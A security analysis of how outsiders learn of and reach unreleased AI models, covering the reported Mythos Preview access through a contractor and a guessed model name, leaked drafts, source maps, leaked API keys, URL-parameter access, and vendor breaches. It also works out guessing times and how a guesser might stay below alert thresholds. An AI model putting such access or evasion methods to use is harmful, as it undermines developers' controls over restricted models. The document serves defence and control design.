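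Lindner also concluded that China must already have access, because "some random Discord online forum" did. A capable state could probably have done what a group of hobbyists did, but Lindner offered no evidence that one had. The part of the method that took the most luck was having someone on staff at the right contractor, and a state may not have had anyone there.

Each organization that Anthropic added to Glasswing in June 2026 had to meet security requirements before joining, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Opens Claude Mythos To 150 Companies*. Such requirements address the risk that Lindner described, but they would protect less against a contractor outside the program whose account had too many permissions.

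### Which controls would have broken the chain?

Security writers responded to the incident by recommending controls, some of which fit the reported facts better than others. Underhill recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, a login check that a stolen password can't satisfy. This is sensible in general, but it would have done little here if the contractor was a willing member of the group, since the contractor could have completed the check. Security Boulevard suggests recording each key's normal pattern of use and raising an alert when the pattern changes, but a few requests for websites might not have changed it much.

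Summer Fowler, quoted in IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), recommends keeping vendors' systems separate, issuing short-lived credentials, and logging which model each person used and why. The logging seems especially useful, because a log that recorded both the account and the model could have shown a contractor's account using a restricted model for the first time on launch day. That would have been suspicious regardless of what the request was about.

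A separate permission for each model is probably the most important control. Limits on sharing credentials can't stop a willing contractor from typing in a friend's questions. A per-model permission would have stopped the contractor too, even though the group knew the model's name.

The table lists the links in the order they reportedly occurred. Answers marked "probably" depend on Bloomberg's account being right.

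| Link in the chain | Control that would have broken it | Does the public record show that the control was absent? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could act through a contractor's access. | Credentials that belong to one person, expire quickly and work only on an approved device. These would not stop a contractor from sending requests on the group's behalf. | No. Security Boulevard reports shared accounts and keys, but The Decoder reports only the contractor's own credentials. |
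| The group knew how Anthropic named and located its models. | A new naming pattern after the Mercor breach, or names with a random part. Either would have made the guess harder without fixing the permissions. | Probably. The guess worked, which suggests that the old pattern still applied. |
| The vendor environment had a route to Mythos Preview. | Separation of restricted models from vendor systems that have no need for them. | Unclear. The group reportedly reached the model from there, but nobody has said whether the vendor needed it for other work. |
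| The system accepted requests for Mythos Preview from an account that apparently had no reason to use it. | A permission list for each model, with a refusal for every account not on it. | Probably. The check was either missing or too broad, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. |
| The group kept using the model for two weeks. | Logs that tie each request to a person and a model, with an alert when a new account uses a restricted model. | No. Anthropic may have had such logs, and hasn't said when it first noticed the group. |

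## How do outsiders find models that have not been announced?

Outsiders can often find an unannounced model without breaking in, because developers prepare launches in systems that are partly public, such as websites, apps and shared code. Some people watch those systems closely for new names. On March 26, 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Fortune reported that the company had left a draft of the announcement where anyone could read it.

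### Unpublished drafts

Anthropic kept the material for its website in a content management system from an outside supplier. According to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), the system made every uploaded file public unless someone changed the setting. Anyone could also query the system for information about its files without logging in, so an outsider could find a draft without having a link to it.

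Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, reviewed the files at Fortune's request and counted close to 3,000 that Anthropic had never published. Many were unused images and logos, but one was a draft blog post with headings and a publication date. It used two names, Claude Mythos and Capybara, apparently for the same model. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the draft described a finished model that was larger and more expensive than Anthropic's Opus models and posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The draft also included a plan to give defenders access first. Fortune's reports mention no key or endpoint that would have let a reader use the model.

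Accounts differ slightly on who found the files. Quartz credits Nolan and says Pauwels and Roy Paz of the security company LayerX assessed them afterwards. Nolan writes that the two researchers located the documents separately. If so, other people could have found them too.

Anthropic closed the store on the day Fortune contacted it. The company blamed "human error" in the configuration and said the drafts didn't involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. A more lasting fix is to make uploads private by default. If an employee then forgets to change the setting, a finished page stays hidden and colleagues will soon notice. Under the old default, forgetting exposed a draft, apparently without anyone at Anthropic noticing.

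Other companies have made similar mistakes. In 2018, Apple's sitemap, a file that lists a website's pages, revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch. Nolan expects AI coding tools to make such discoveries more common, because they can search large collections of files and spot naming patterns that a person might miss.

Partners also prepare announcements, and the developer doesn't control their websites. In August 2025 the code-sharing site GitHub accidentally published a post about OpenAI's unreleased GPT-5. Android Authority (2025) reported that the post described the model's four variants and its improvements in reasoning. A Reddit user found the post before GitHub withdrew it.

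### Code in apps and websites

A developer often adds support for a new model to its app before launch and hides it behind a switch. But a browser has to download a web page's code to run it, so anyone can read that code, including the parts that are switched off.

TestingCatalog, a site that reports on unreleased AI features, found references to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in the ChatGPT web app before those models came out in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said that they were a couple of weeks away, so the discovery mainly showed that OpenAI was preparing to release them. A developer can prevent this kind of leak by keeping new names on its servers and sending them only to accounts that are allowed to use the models.

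Anthropic exposed source code from Claude Code, its coding tool, on March 31, 2026, five days after the Fortune report. Companies usually compress code before they distribute it, which makes it hard for people to read. Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map, a file that connects the compressed code to the original so that engineers can trace errors. The 59.8-megabyte file let anyone reconstruct roughly 512,000 lines of code, according to TechSpot (2026). Copies appeared on GitHub within hours.

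The exposed code was part of the "harness," the software around the model that directs its use of other tools and limits what it does. The code included no model weights, and Anthropic said that no credentials or sensitive customer data were involved. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, wrote that this leak could hurt the company more than the leak of the draft blog post, because competitors could study the harness to improve their own products. Paz found further evidence in the code that Anthropic was about to launch Capybara, probably in a fast and a slow version.

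Paz thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that and called the exposure a packaging error. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards failed to catch a very large file that didn't belong in the release. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. A simple remedy would be to automatically block any release that contains a source map.

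### Model lists and error messages

Employees testing new models need a longer model menu in their apps than customers do. In April 2026, OpenAI's internal menu briefly appeared for some paying users of Codex, its coding tool. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that the list included GPT-5.5, oai-2.1, arcanine and several checkpoints named glacier-alpha. Altman had been hinting at a release that same week, so GPT-5.5 was not much of a surprise, but outsiders learned from the other names about models that OpenAI hadn't mentioned. Windows Report's *GPT-5.5 Release Date Looks Set for Today* repeated PiunikaWeb's story, so it adds little confirmation.

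An API can reveal the names of unannounced models through the list of models it returns to customers' software. To prevent leaks through both kinds of list, the server should work out which models an account may use and return only those.

Error messages are harder to strip of internal details because engineers want them to be specific. On March 2, 2026, Corey Noles, a technology journalist, triggered a cybersecurity block in Codex. The error named the model gpt-5.4-ab-arm1-1020-1p-codexswic-ev3 before OpenAI had announced GPT-5.4. Noles (2026) explains in *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* that such strings are internal names for particular deployments, and that customers normally see simpler names.

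Noles tried to decode the rest of the string, but much of that is guesswork. He reads "ab" as a test that compares versions of a model on different users, and "arm1" as a type of hardware. The second reading may well be wrong, since "arm" is also the usual word for one group in such a test. Other users reported nearly identical strings, so a one-off typing error is unlikely. Noles may even have been using GPT-5.4 without choosing it. He thought Codex had become faster, but admitted that excitement could explain the impression.

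A developer can prevent error messages from revealing internal names by replacing those names with public ones before the messages leave its servers. It can keep the full messages in its own logs.

### Public code repositories

OpenAI develops Codex partly in a public GitHub repository (a shared store of code), where anyone can read the pull requests that engineers use to propose changes. When engineers prepare the tool for a new model, they may have to refer to that model in public code.

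In late February 2026 an OpenAI engineer proposed a change to how Codex handles images, for use with "GPT-5.4 or newer." Within hours someone replaced the name with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model already on sale, and overwrote the earlier version, but users had already posted screenshots. PiunikaWeb (2026) said the name might have been a slip or a placeholder, but a second pull request soon mentioned a fast mode for GPT-5.4. An OpenAI employee also posted and then deleted a screenshot of the model in a Codex menu. The name was genuine, since by April OpenAI had a restricted model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*.

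Quick edits like these can draw attention to a name, and they don't remove anyone's screenshots. It is safer to develop support for a new model in a private repository and publish it at launch, or to use a placeholder name until then.

The leaked Claude Code source contained a feature that automatically removes Anthropic-specific names when someone uses the tool to write code for public repositories. The developer Alex Kim, quoted in Scientific American, called it "a one-way door" because a user can force it on but not off. The feature could not stop a source map in Anthropic's own release from exposing the source code, which is how outsiders learned of the feature.

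### Anonymous trials

Developers also show unreleased models to the public on purpose, without saying whose they are. The best-known place for this is Arena (formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines an unreleased model as one whose weights are not open and that no public API or service offers. Arena gives each unreleased model its own anonymous label and collects votes until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes. It then sends the results privately to the developer and removes the model. The developer can withdraw the model sooner.

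Unlike a leaked name, a trial shows visitors how well the model answers but doesn't tell them its real name or maker, though they may try to guess. In return, the developer gets ratings and conversations from real users, which help it choose between versions. LMArena presents these trials as a way to open up tests that companies would otherwise run in private.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 2 million comparisons on Arena, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that an undisclosed policy had let a small group of favored developers test many variants privately and release only the best performer, so the public helped test models whose results it never saw. Arena's current policy is public and lets every developer test several variants, but the results of anonymous tests still go to the developer.

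Anonymous trials also take place outside ranking sites. In August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to models from many companies. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reported that the model's unnamed provider kept every prompt. Users were therefore giving information to a company they couldn't identify.

### A leaked name and a leaked key

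Outsiders can learn that a model exists from a leaked name, and they may be able to use the model if a key to it leaks. In 2025, keys to models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, leaked at least twice.

The first key was in a settings file that an xAI employee had put in a public GitHub repository. Programmers often store keys in such files for their software to read, then accidentally upload the files with the rest of a project. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed credentials, found the key on March 2 and sent the employee an automatic warning. The key still worked on April 30, 59 days later, when the security researcher Philippe Caturegli publicized it on LinkedIn.

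KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported GitGuardian's finding that the key gave access to at least 60 private models and models fine-tuned, or trained further, for particular purposes. The models included grok-2.5V, which seemed to be unreleased, a research version of it, and grok-spacex-2024-11-04, which was apparently trained on data from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Someone with the key might have been able to extract SpaceX's own information by questioning such a model carefully. GitGuardian chose not to investigate that possibility and reported the key to xAI. Neither account says that an attacker used the key.

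xAI took 12 hours to answer, and then asked GitGuardian to resubmit the report through a program that pays people for finding security flaws. A few hours later the repository disappeared and the key stopped working.

The second leak came on July 13, when Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), uploaded a script containing an xAI key. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest of them four days old. The site described them only as models that xAI used, so some may already have been public. The repository was taken down after Caturegli emailed Elez, but the key still worked when the story appeared on July 14, so the reported exposure lasted at least a day and has no known end date. The July story also calls the person behind the first leak a DOGE employee, but the site's May story says that person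 was on xAI's technical staff, which fits the x.ai email address that GitGuardian found.

Deleting the file doesn't disable copies of the key, so the owner has to revoke the key itself. Scanning code before upload would prevent many of these leaks, and the key leaked in March would have been nearly useless if it had expired after a day. xAI could also have limited the damage by restricting each key to the few models its owner needed.

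Outsiders can sometimes open an unreleased model by making a small change to a web address, without stealing a key. For about two hours one Friday in November 2024, ChatGPT users could reach what seemed to be the full version of OpenAI's o1, then available only as a preview, by changing a parameter in the address. OpenAI told Tom's Guide that it had been preparing limited outside access and "ran into an issue" (*OpenAI’s o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild*, 2024). Those users presumably had ordinary accounts, so the fault was probably in authorization.

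### Does early disclosure do harm?

One argument for secrecy is that small details can help an intruder later. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the group that reached Mythos Preview in April used leaked information to guide its guess. Paz similarly said that the details of internal APIs and processes exposed in the Claude Code leak could help sophisticated attackers work around safeguards. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a rival that learns about a model early has more time to respond.

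However, the April group's knowledge reportedly came from the Mercor breach, not from the draft blog post. Anthropic had already announced the model by the time the group got in. There is no public evidence that the March drafts helped anyone use the model.

The case for disclosing unannounced models is that they could affect people who have no say in how developers handle them. Anthropic's draft warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. The company publicly acknowledged the model only after Fortune asked about it. By November 2026, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' internal models could be released safely, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026). If the companies keep such models internal, there may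 be no launch at which the public learns about them.

This argument is fairly weak for Mythos, because the leak brought the news forward by only twelve days. It is stronger for a model that a company uses internally for months and does not plan to sell.

Developers can also disclose such models themselves. According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an internal system, "Model 2," that outperformed Claude Mythos 5. Readers learned that a stronger model existed without knowing its identifier or endpoint. Disclosure seems better than relying on leaks, which reveal whatever somebody forgot to protect, whether or not it matters to the public. But the developer chooses what to leave out, and journalists may still find things it would have preferred not to mention.

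How a finder handles a discovery also affects the harm. Fortune told Anthropic about the open store, and Anthropic had secured it by the time the story came out. Caturegli posted about the first xAI key on LinkedIn while the key still worked, which could have sent other people looking for it. The post also got the key revoked, which GitGuardian's private warning to the employee two months earlier had not done.

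## Does a secret or unguessable name protect a model?

Names of unannounced models leak so often that a developer should assume outsiders will learn any name it uses. An unguessable name offers some protection, but only until someone copies it from a log or a screenshot. The dependable protection is to check on every request whether the account is allowed to use the model.

### From request to answer

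Suppose a fictional developer has a public model named slate-r4-d12 and an unreleased one named basalt-r7-d41. A contractor who tests Slate sends a request that names Basalt instead. A well-built server handles the request in four steps:

1. Authentication: the server checks the key in the request and finds that it belongs to the contractor's account.
2. Lookup: the server finds basalt-r7-d41 in its list of models, along with the machines that run it.
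3. Authorization: the server checks whether the contractor's account may use basalt-r7-d41. It may not, so the server sends a refusal and stops.
4. Answer: if the account had permission, the server would run the text through the model and send back the result.

Without the third step, any valid key gives access to any model. The third step can also be too broad, which is harder to notice. The server might check only whether the account may use the testing system, which runs both Slate and Basalt. The contractor could then get Basalt by changing one word in the request, which would look normal because the key is valid and the model exists. Kyars attributes the Mythos Preview incident to a check of this kind.

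The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, illustrates the flaw with a bank. A customer changes the account number at the end of a web address from 901 to 523 and sees a stranger's transactions. OWASP recommends checking permission for the specific object on every request, since access to one object of a type doesn't imply access to all of them. It also prefers rules that can include a person's project, device or working hours over rules based only on job roles. A role such as "evaluator" easily grows to cover every model that any evaluator has needed.

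Security organizations have several names for this flaw. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* lists "broken object level authorization" as the first of OWASP's API risks. The object is whatever the identifier points to, in this case a model. MITRE's *CWE-425*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, uses "direct request" for a website's failure to enforce permissions on all its restricted addresses. MITRE discourages the older term "forced browsing" because readers could take it to include other attacks. "Broken object level authorization" is the better fit for a changed model identifier, and "direct request" for a changed web address.

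MITRE traces the weakness to a false assumption that users can reach a page only by the intended route. A developer makes that assumption when it hides a model from the menu but still lets the server run it. OpenAI's accidental exposure of o1 in 2024 may have been this kind of mistake. OWASP warns developers never to rely on checks that run on the user's device, because users can often bypass them easily.

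The flaw is old and common. Broken access control, the wider category, still tops OWASP's 2025 list of web risks, and CPO Magazine reports that 3.73 percent of the applications tested had at least one weakness in that category. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and Australia's cyber security center, cites a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million financial files.

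According to CISA, the problem persists because each use is different, so no standard software can fix it. A company can buy a login system, but only the developer knows which contractor should be able to use which model. CISA recommends testing with accounts at several levels of privilege and warns that automated scanners can miss the flaw. For an unreleased model, that means sending it a request from every type of account before launch and confirming that the system denies access to each account without permission.

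### How long a guess takes

Cryptographers have long held that a system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, stated this rule in the nineteenth century, and the American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system." A model's name is part of the system. Many people type it and many programs store it, so the developer can't keep it as secret as a key.

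Each of the fictional developer's model names combines one of four tiers, all named after types of rock, with one of ten release numbers and a code for one of 60 possible dates. That makes 4 × 10 × 60 = 2,400 possible names. Security engineers measure such numbers in bits, where each extra bit doubles the possibilities, and 2,400 is about 11 bits. A program that tries one name a second can try them all in 40 minutes and finds a given model in 20 minutes on average.

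Knowing part of the name makes the search much shorter. Someone who learns the tier and release number from a leaked menu has only the 60 dates left to try, which takes a minute. Limiting each account to one try a minute would lengthen the full search to 40 hours, but someone with ten accounts could finish in four hours.

If the developer replaces the name with a random 128-bit number, nobody will guess it. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, and a program trying a billion a second would need around 10²² years to try them all. But if an employee shares a screenshot that shows the name, anyone who sees the screenshot will know it.

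A per-model authorization check blocks both the guesser who finds basalt-r7-d41 and the person who copies the random name from the screenshot. It doesn't stop someone who has borrowed an authorized user's key, but an unguessable name probably wouldn't either, since the authorized user already knows the name.

### Addresses that work as keys

Some websites deliberately use an unguessable address instead of a login, so anyone who has the address can get in. Examples include the link in a password-reset email and the private address of a Google calendar. *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, Tennison's guidance for the web standards body W3C, describes how these addresses work.

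This design makes access easy to pass on. A meeting organizer can send a link to one person at each company, who can then forward it to the right colleagues. For a restricted model, this is a serious drawback, because the developer wants to decide who gets in.

Tennison recommends at least 120 random bits, which rules out guessing, so the remaining danger is that the address leaks. Web servers write addresses into their logs, and browsers keep them in their history. A page can pass its own address to other sites when it loads an image from them or a visitor follows a link. Some browsers also send addresses to their makers to check for fraud. A model identifier is usually sent in the body of the request instead of in the address, so it avoids some of these routes, but it still ends up in settings files, usage reports and error messages.

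W3C's contributors disagreed about whether to encourage the use of capability URLs. Mendelsohn (2014), in *Comments on "Good Practices for Capability URLs" FPWD*, objected that the web isn't designed to keep addresses secret. The draft warned that capability URLs are secure only in tightly controlled circumstances. Rob Meijer replied that the same is true of passwords and cookies, and argued that capability URLs should be the default choice.

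Passwords leak too, as Meijer points out, but people and software already treat them as secrets. Login pages hide passwords as users type, and scanning services search public code for exposed keys. Few tools would do the same for a model name, and staff would need to say it aloud in meetings. Using actual keys would be simpler than teaching everyone to handle model names like passwords.

Tennison and CISA seem to disagree about UUIDs, a standard format for 128-bit identifiers. Tennison accepts random UUIDs as unguessable enough for a capability URL. CISA recommends UUIDs as replacements for readable identifiers in web addresses, but adds that they "should not be used for security capabilities," meaning that having one shouldn't be enough to gain access. CISA's rule is better for models, because a UUID in a log is as easy to copy as any other name.

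### Permissions and aliases

OWASP advises servers to refuse requests for a model that their rules don't mention. This matters most when a new model arrives. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* includes a rule that denies every model except those on a list, so a model that Amazon adds later stays blocked until an administrator lists it. AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* includes a rule that denies one named model, which would not block a new model that the account's other permissions allow.

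OpenAI's *Projects* says that customers can also give each project either a list of permitted models or a list of forbidden ones. Customers use these settings to restrict their own staff, so they aren't evidence of how OpenAI or Amazon guards unreleased models. But they do show that per-model permission is an ordinary feature that a developer could also require of its vendors.

A list of permitted models is somewhat inconvenient, because people can't use a new model until someone adds it. To avoid this, an administrator might permit "basalt-*", meaning any name that starts with basalt, but that would let the account use every future Basalt model, including unreleased ones.

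A model may also have more than one name. In *O1 dated model id blocked, but unqualified model id works*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the API accepted o1-preview but refused o1-preview-2024-09-12, apparently a dated name for the same model. This was only an inconvenience, but it would be worse if a forgotten alias gave users access to a model that the server refuses under its main name. CISA advises programmers to convert inputs to a standard form before checking permissions. For models, the server should identify the model a name refers to before checking whether the user has permission to use it.

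### What a refusal gives away

A server can block access to a model and still confirm that it exists. Suppose someone tries 2,400 names in 40 minutes, and the server answers "not allowed" to basalt-r7-d41 and "no such model" to the rest. The guesser still can't use Basalt, but the server has disclosed its tier, release number and date.

The web has separate codes for the two answers, 403 for forbidden and 404 for not found, but a server doesn't have to use both. API Handyman, a blog about API design, quotes the HTTP standard, which lets a server return a 404 for a resource if it "is not willing to disclose that one exists." MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, gives the same advice.

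Many systems reveal more by default. JFrog's *Hide Existence of Unauthorized Resources* says the company's software reveals a protected item's existence to logged-in users unless an administrator turns on the 404 reply. In an API Handyman poll of Twitter users about such requests, 54 percent favored 403 (forbidden) and 24 percent favored 404 (not found). In the forum post about o1, OpenAI's API combined the two answers, returning a message that the model "does not exist or you do not have access to it."

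The replies have to match in timing as well as wording. If the server rejects unknown names at once but spends longer checking permissions for real ones, a patient guesser can measure the difference. Identical replies also prevent employees from telling a typing error from a missing permission, but the server can record the real reason in an internal log for support staff. If the developer has already announced the model, a plain "not allowed" is more helpful.

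### Choosing and retiring names

A developer can give each partner a different name for the same model. If one of those names appears on a forum, the developer knows which partner to ask about it and can withdraw that name without affecting the others. Tennison suggests this for capability URLs, where revoking a single shared address cuts off everyone who uses it. A leaked name identifies only the partner it was given to, so the developer still needs individual accounts and logs to find the person responsible.

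The names partners use for models can also be meaningless to everyone else. CodePath's programming course material describes giving each user a private list of choices. With this method, a partner might request "model 3," and the server would look it up in that partner's list. Someone who sent the same request from another account would get the third model on that account's list, or nothing.

Staff need internal names for models long before launch, and codenames let them discuss a model without revealing its version or release date. But codenames aren't hard to guess. A word picked at random from a list of 2,000 common words has about 11 bits of entropy, roughly the same as the fictional developer's scheme. If every codename is a type of rock, an attacker has far fewer words to try.

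Old names need attention too. Akamai's *What Is OWASP API Top 10* describes the risk that attackers will use outdated endpoints that developers have forgotten. A retired model may run on a server that lacks the current permission rules. Tennison notes that a server can mark a withdrawn address as permanently gone, which requires keeping a record of the address but prevents its reuse. The same record is useful for model names, because reusing an old name for a new model might give everyone with permission for the old model access to the new one.

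### Catching someone who guesses

Wrong guesses at a model's name produce failed requests that the developer can log. CISA recommends that organizations record tampering attempts and raise alerts about them, and notes that 403 and 404 replies are associated with systematic guessing. Harmless software also produces many of these replies, since a program with a misspelled model name may repeat the same failed request thousands of times. An alert should therefore count how many different wrong names an account tries, because twenty different names that follow the developer's own naming pattern are much more suspicious than one wrong name repeated 20,000 times.

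A careful guesser could stay below the threshold. Trying all 2,400 names at one an hour would take 100 days, or ten days with ten accounts. The alert therefore needs to count failed guesses across all the accounts at a vendor, though it will still miss someone who spreads the guesses widely enough.

Decoy names, which follow the naming pattern but lead to no real model, can catch guessers who are slow or use many accounts, because any request for a decoy raises an alarm. If the developer adds nine decoys, someone who tries names in random order is equally likely to hit Basalt or any one of the decoys first, so they have a 90 percent chance of triggering an alarm before finding Basalt. No honest user should have a reason to request a decoy, so a single request is enough to start an investigation. The developer could also put a different decoy in the documents it gives each vendor, so that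 a request for one would suggest which vendor's documents had leaked.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has tested decoys more generally in trials with 121 organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that decoys can uncover hidden intrusions, but that defenders need data and context to separate useful alarms from noise. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* also warns of a false sense of security. That warning applies to model names too, because a person who already has the correct name makes no wrong guesses and never touches a decoy.

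### What obscurity is still worth

Kyars argues that discovering, reaching and using a model are a single problem to be solved by authorization. That seems right for reaching and using a model, but authorization alone doesn't hide its existence, as the 403 reply shows. A developer that wants to keep a launch secret also needs discreet names and replies that don't reveal whether a model exists.

A better argument for obscurity is that authorization checks sometimes fail. Suppose an administrator mistakenly gives a contractor's account too many permissions and nobody notices for a week. If there are only 2,400 possible names, a curious contractor could quickly find the model by guessing. With a random name, the contractor would have to see the name somewhere first, and the mistake might do no harm. Underhill recommends unpredictable endpoints, and OWASP's guidance, as CodePath quotes it, treats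 complex identifiers as an extra layer of defense. OWASP's own cheat sheet says that randomizing identifiers is "generally not sufficient by itself."

If an attacker needs forty hours to guess a model's name, a security team has time to respond, but the delay helps only if the guessing triggers an alert. Once the name leaks, there is no delay. A developer can't predict when that will happen, so it can't count on any particular amount of time.

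Random names also make permissions harder to check. An auditor who finds basalt-r7-d41 on a contractor's permission list can see at once that the contractor has access to an unreleased model. If the list contains strings of 32 random letters and digits instead, the auditor has to look up each one and may skip some. Staff could also paste the wrong string into a list without noticing. Switching to random names everywhere might therefore make permission errors more common, even though the names were meant to guard against those errors.

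The developer can avoid most of this drawback by keeping the readable name and adding a short random ending, as in basalt-r7-d41-k7mq2xhp. Eight characters from a set of 32 give 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion possible endings. At one try a second, a guesser who knew the rest of the name would need about 35,000 years to try them all. Auditors can still read the first part, and permission tools can show the name without the ending. If the ending leaks, the developer can replace it without changing the name that people use.

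## How do contractors, vendors and partners widen access?

Permission checks keep out only unauthorized people, and every large developer authorizes some outsiders. It hires companies to produce training data, test its models and run its servers. Its staff also discuss unreleased models in software that other companies supply. Each arrangement extends access to people and machines that the developer doesn't control.

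### Who gets access, and to what

| Outside party | Why the developer needs it | What it can usually reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data-labeling and training-data firms | They recruit people to write, rate and correct the examples that a model learns from. | Information about training projects, and sometimes use of a model in development. |
| Independent evaluators | They look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, so that the developer isn't the only judge of its own model. | Use of unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off. They rarely need the weights. |
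| Cloud and model hosts | Few developers own enough computing power to train and serve their models alone. | The weights, which sit on the host's machines. |
| Preview partners | They try a model early, often to fix their own software before attackers have a similar tool. | Use of a restricted model. They get weights only if they run it on their own machines. |
| Suppliers of business software | The developer needs tools for hiring, sales, meetings and messages, like any other company. | Information, including what staff write about unreleased models. |

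A cloud host could do the most damage, although protected hardware can hide the weights even from the host's staff. The other parties mostly need model outputs or information, so a developer should rarely have to send any of them a model file. Mistral sent one to an early customer, and one of the customer's employees leaked it.

Companies often connect their business software products to each other, so that a meeting tool can post its transcript in the company chat, for example. An intruder who gets into one product may be able to use these connections to reach the others. Even a product that seems harmless, such as a payroll tool, may therefore affect model security, though few companies consider this when choosing one.

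Access can also extend to a supplier's own suppliers. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the intruders who broke into the model host Fireworks in October 2026 got chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of workspaces at Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. Notion was one of more than 10,000 Fireworks customers, by Greig's count. Many Notion users had probably never heard of Fireworks, or of the cloud provider where the second Fireworks intrusion began.

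Data can be stolen from a supplier's service without the supplier being at fault. Meta said in October 2026 that hackers had taken source code and the personal data of 1,500 people from its GitHub repositories. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* that the hackers used stolen credentials, so the theft isn't evidence of a weakness in GitHub itself.

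### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce training data. When hackers got into its systems in March 2026, the three-year-old company was worth $10 billion, and its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A company like this has to tell its experts what to write, so it learns what its customers want their models to get better at.

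The break-in at Mercor started with LiteLLM, a free third-party package that lets a program send requests to more than 100 language models through one interface. Programmers download it nearly 95 million times a month, according to TechInformed. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in some versions. On any machine that installed one of them, the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attackers.

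LiteLLM suspects that TeamPCP got in through Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code, according to TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach*. Hackers had recently stolen privileged access tokens from Trivy. If LiteLLM is right, a developer could have audited Mercor thoroughly and still missed that the attack began at Trivy, two suppliers further back.

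Mercor confirms that LiteLLM was the cause of its data breach. In a public report on its completed investigation, Mercor (2026) describes LiteLLM versions that attackers had designed to steal credentials. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts dated June 25, calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool," apparently by mistake, since that description fits Trivy but not LiteLLM.

It's harder to establish what the attackers took. Lapsus$, the extortion group, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. It posted samples that seemed to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Hausfeld, describes a legal complaint that lists about 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidates'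 records, or roughly 4.15 terabytes in total. The complaint cites public reporting, so it probably repeats the hackers' claim rather than confirming it.

Nobody has explained publicly how Lapsus$ got the data. Nolan cites researchers at the security firm Wiz who think TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$. TeamPCP could have passed on stolen credentials, but that is a guess.

Mercor concluded that the breach had exposed sensitive information about only a small fraction of its almost five million experts, and it found no evidence of fraud, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. A class action covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). That is under 1 percent of five million, so both accounts could be true.

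Mercor also said that the breach had a limited effect on customers' data because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. The company has an obvious interest in playing down the breach, but the explanation is plausible, since Mercor would hold less data from those customers.

The public record doesn't show exactly which developers lost information. Meta paused its work with Mercor in early April and later ended it, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. Mercor privately gave each customer its own findings, and none of the three developers appears to have published them. The best public hint concerns Anthropic. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April reportedly used data from this breach to guess its location. The Next Web reported in April that the breach had exposed training methods for leading models, but Mercor's published findings don't confirm this.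 No one has reported a theft of weights.

Mercor lost a major customer because of the breach but apparently kept its investors' confidence. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July the company was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. Developers therefore shouldn't count on the market to punish careless vendors.

### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

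Four former DOGE employees founded the security startup Cathedral in 2026. One of them, Marko Elez, had exposed an xAI key the year before. On October 26 Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours.

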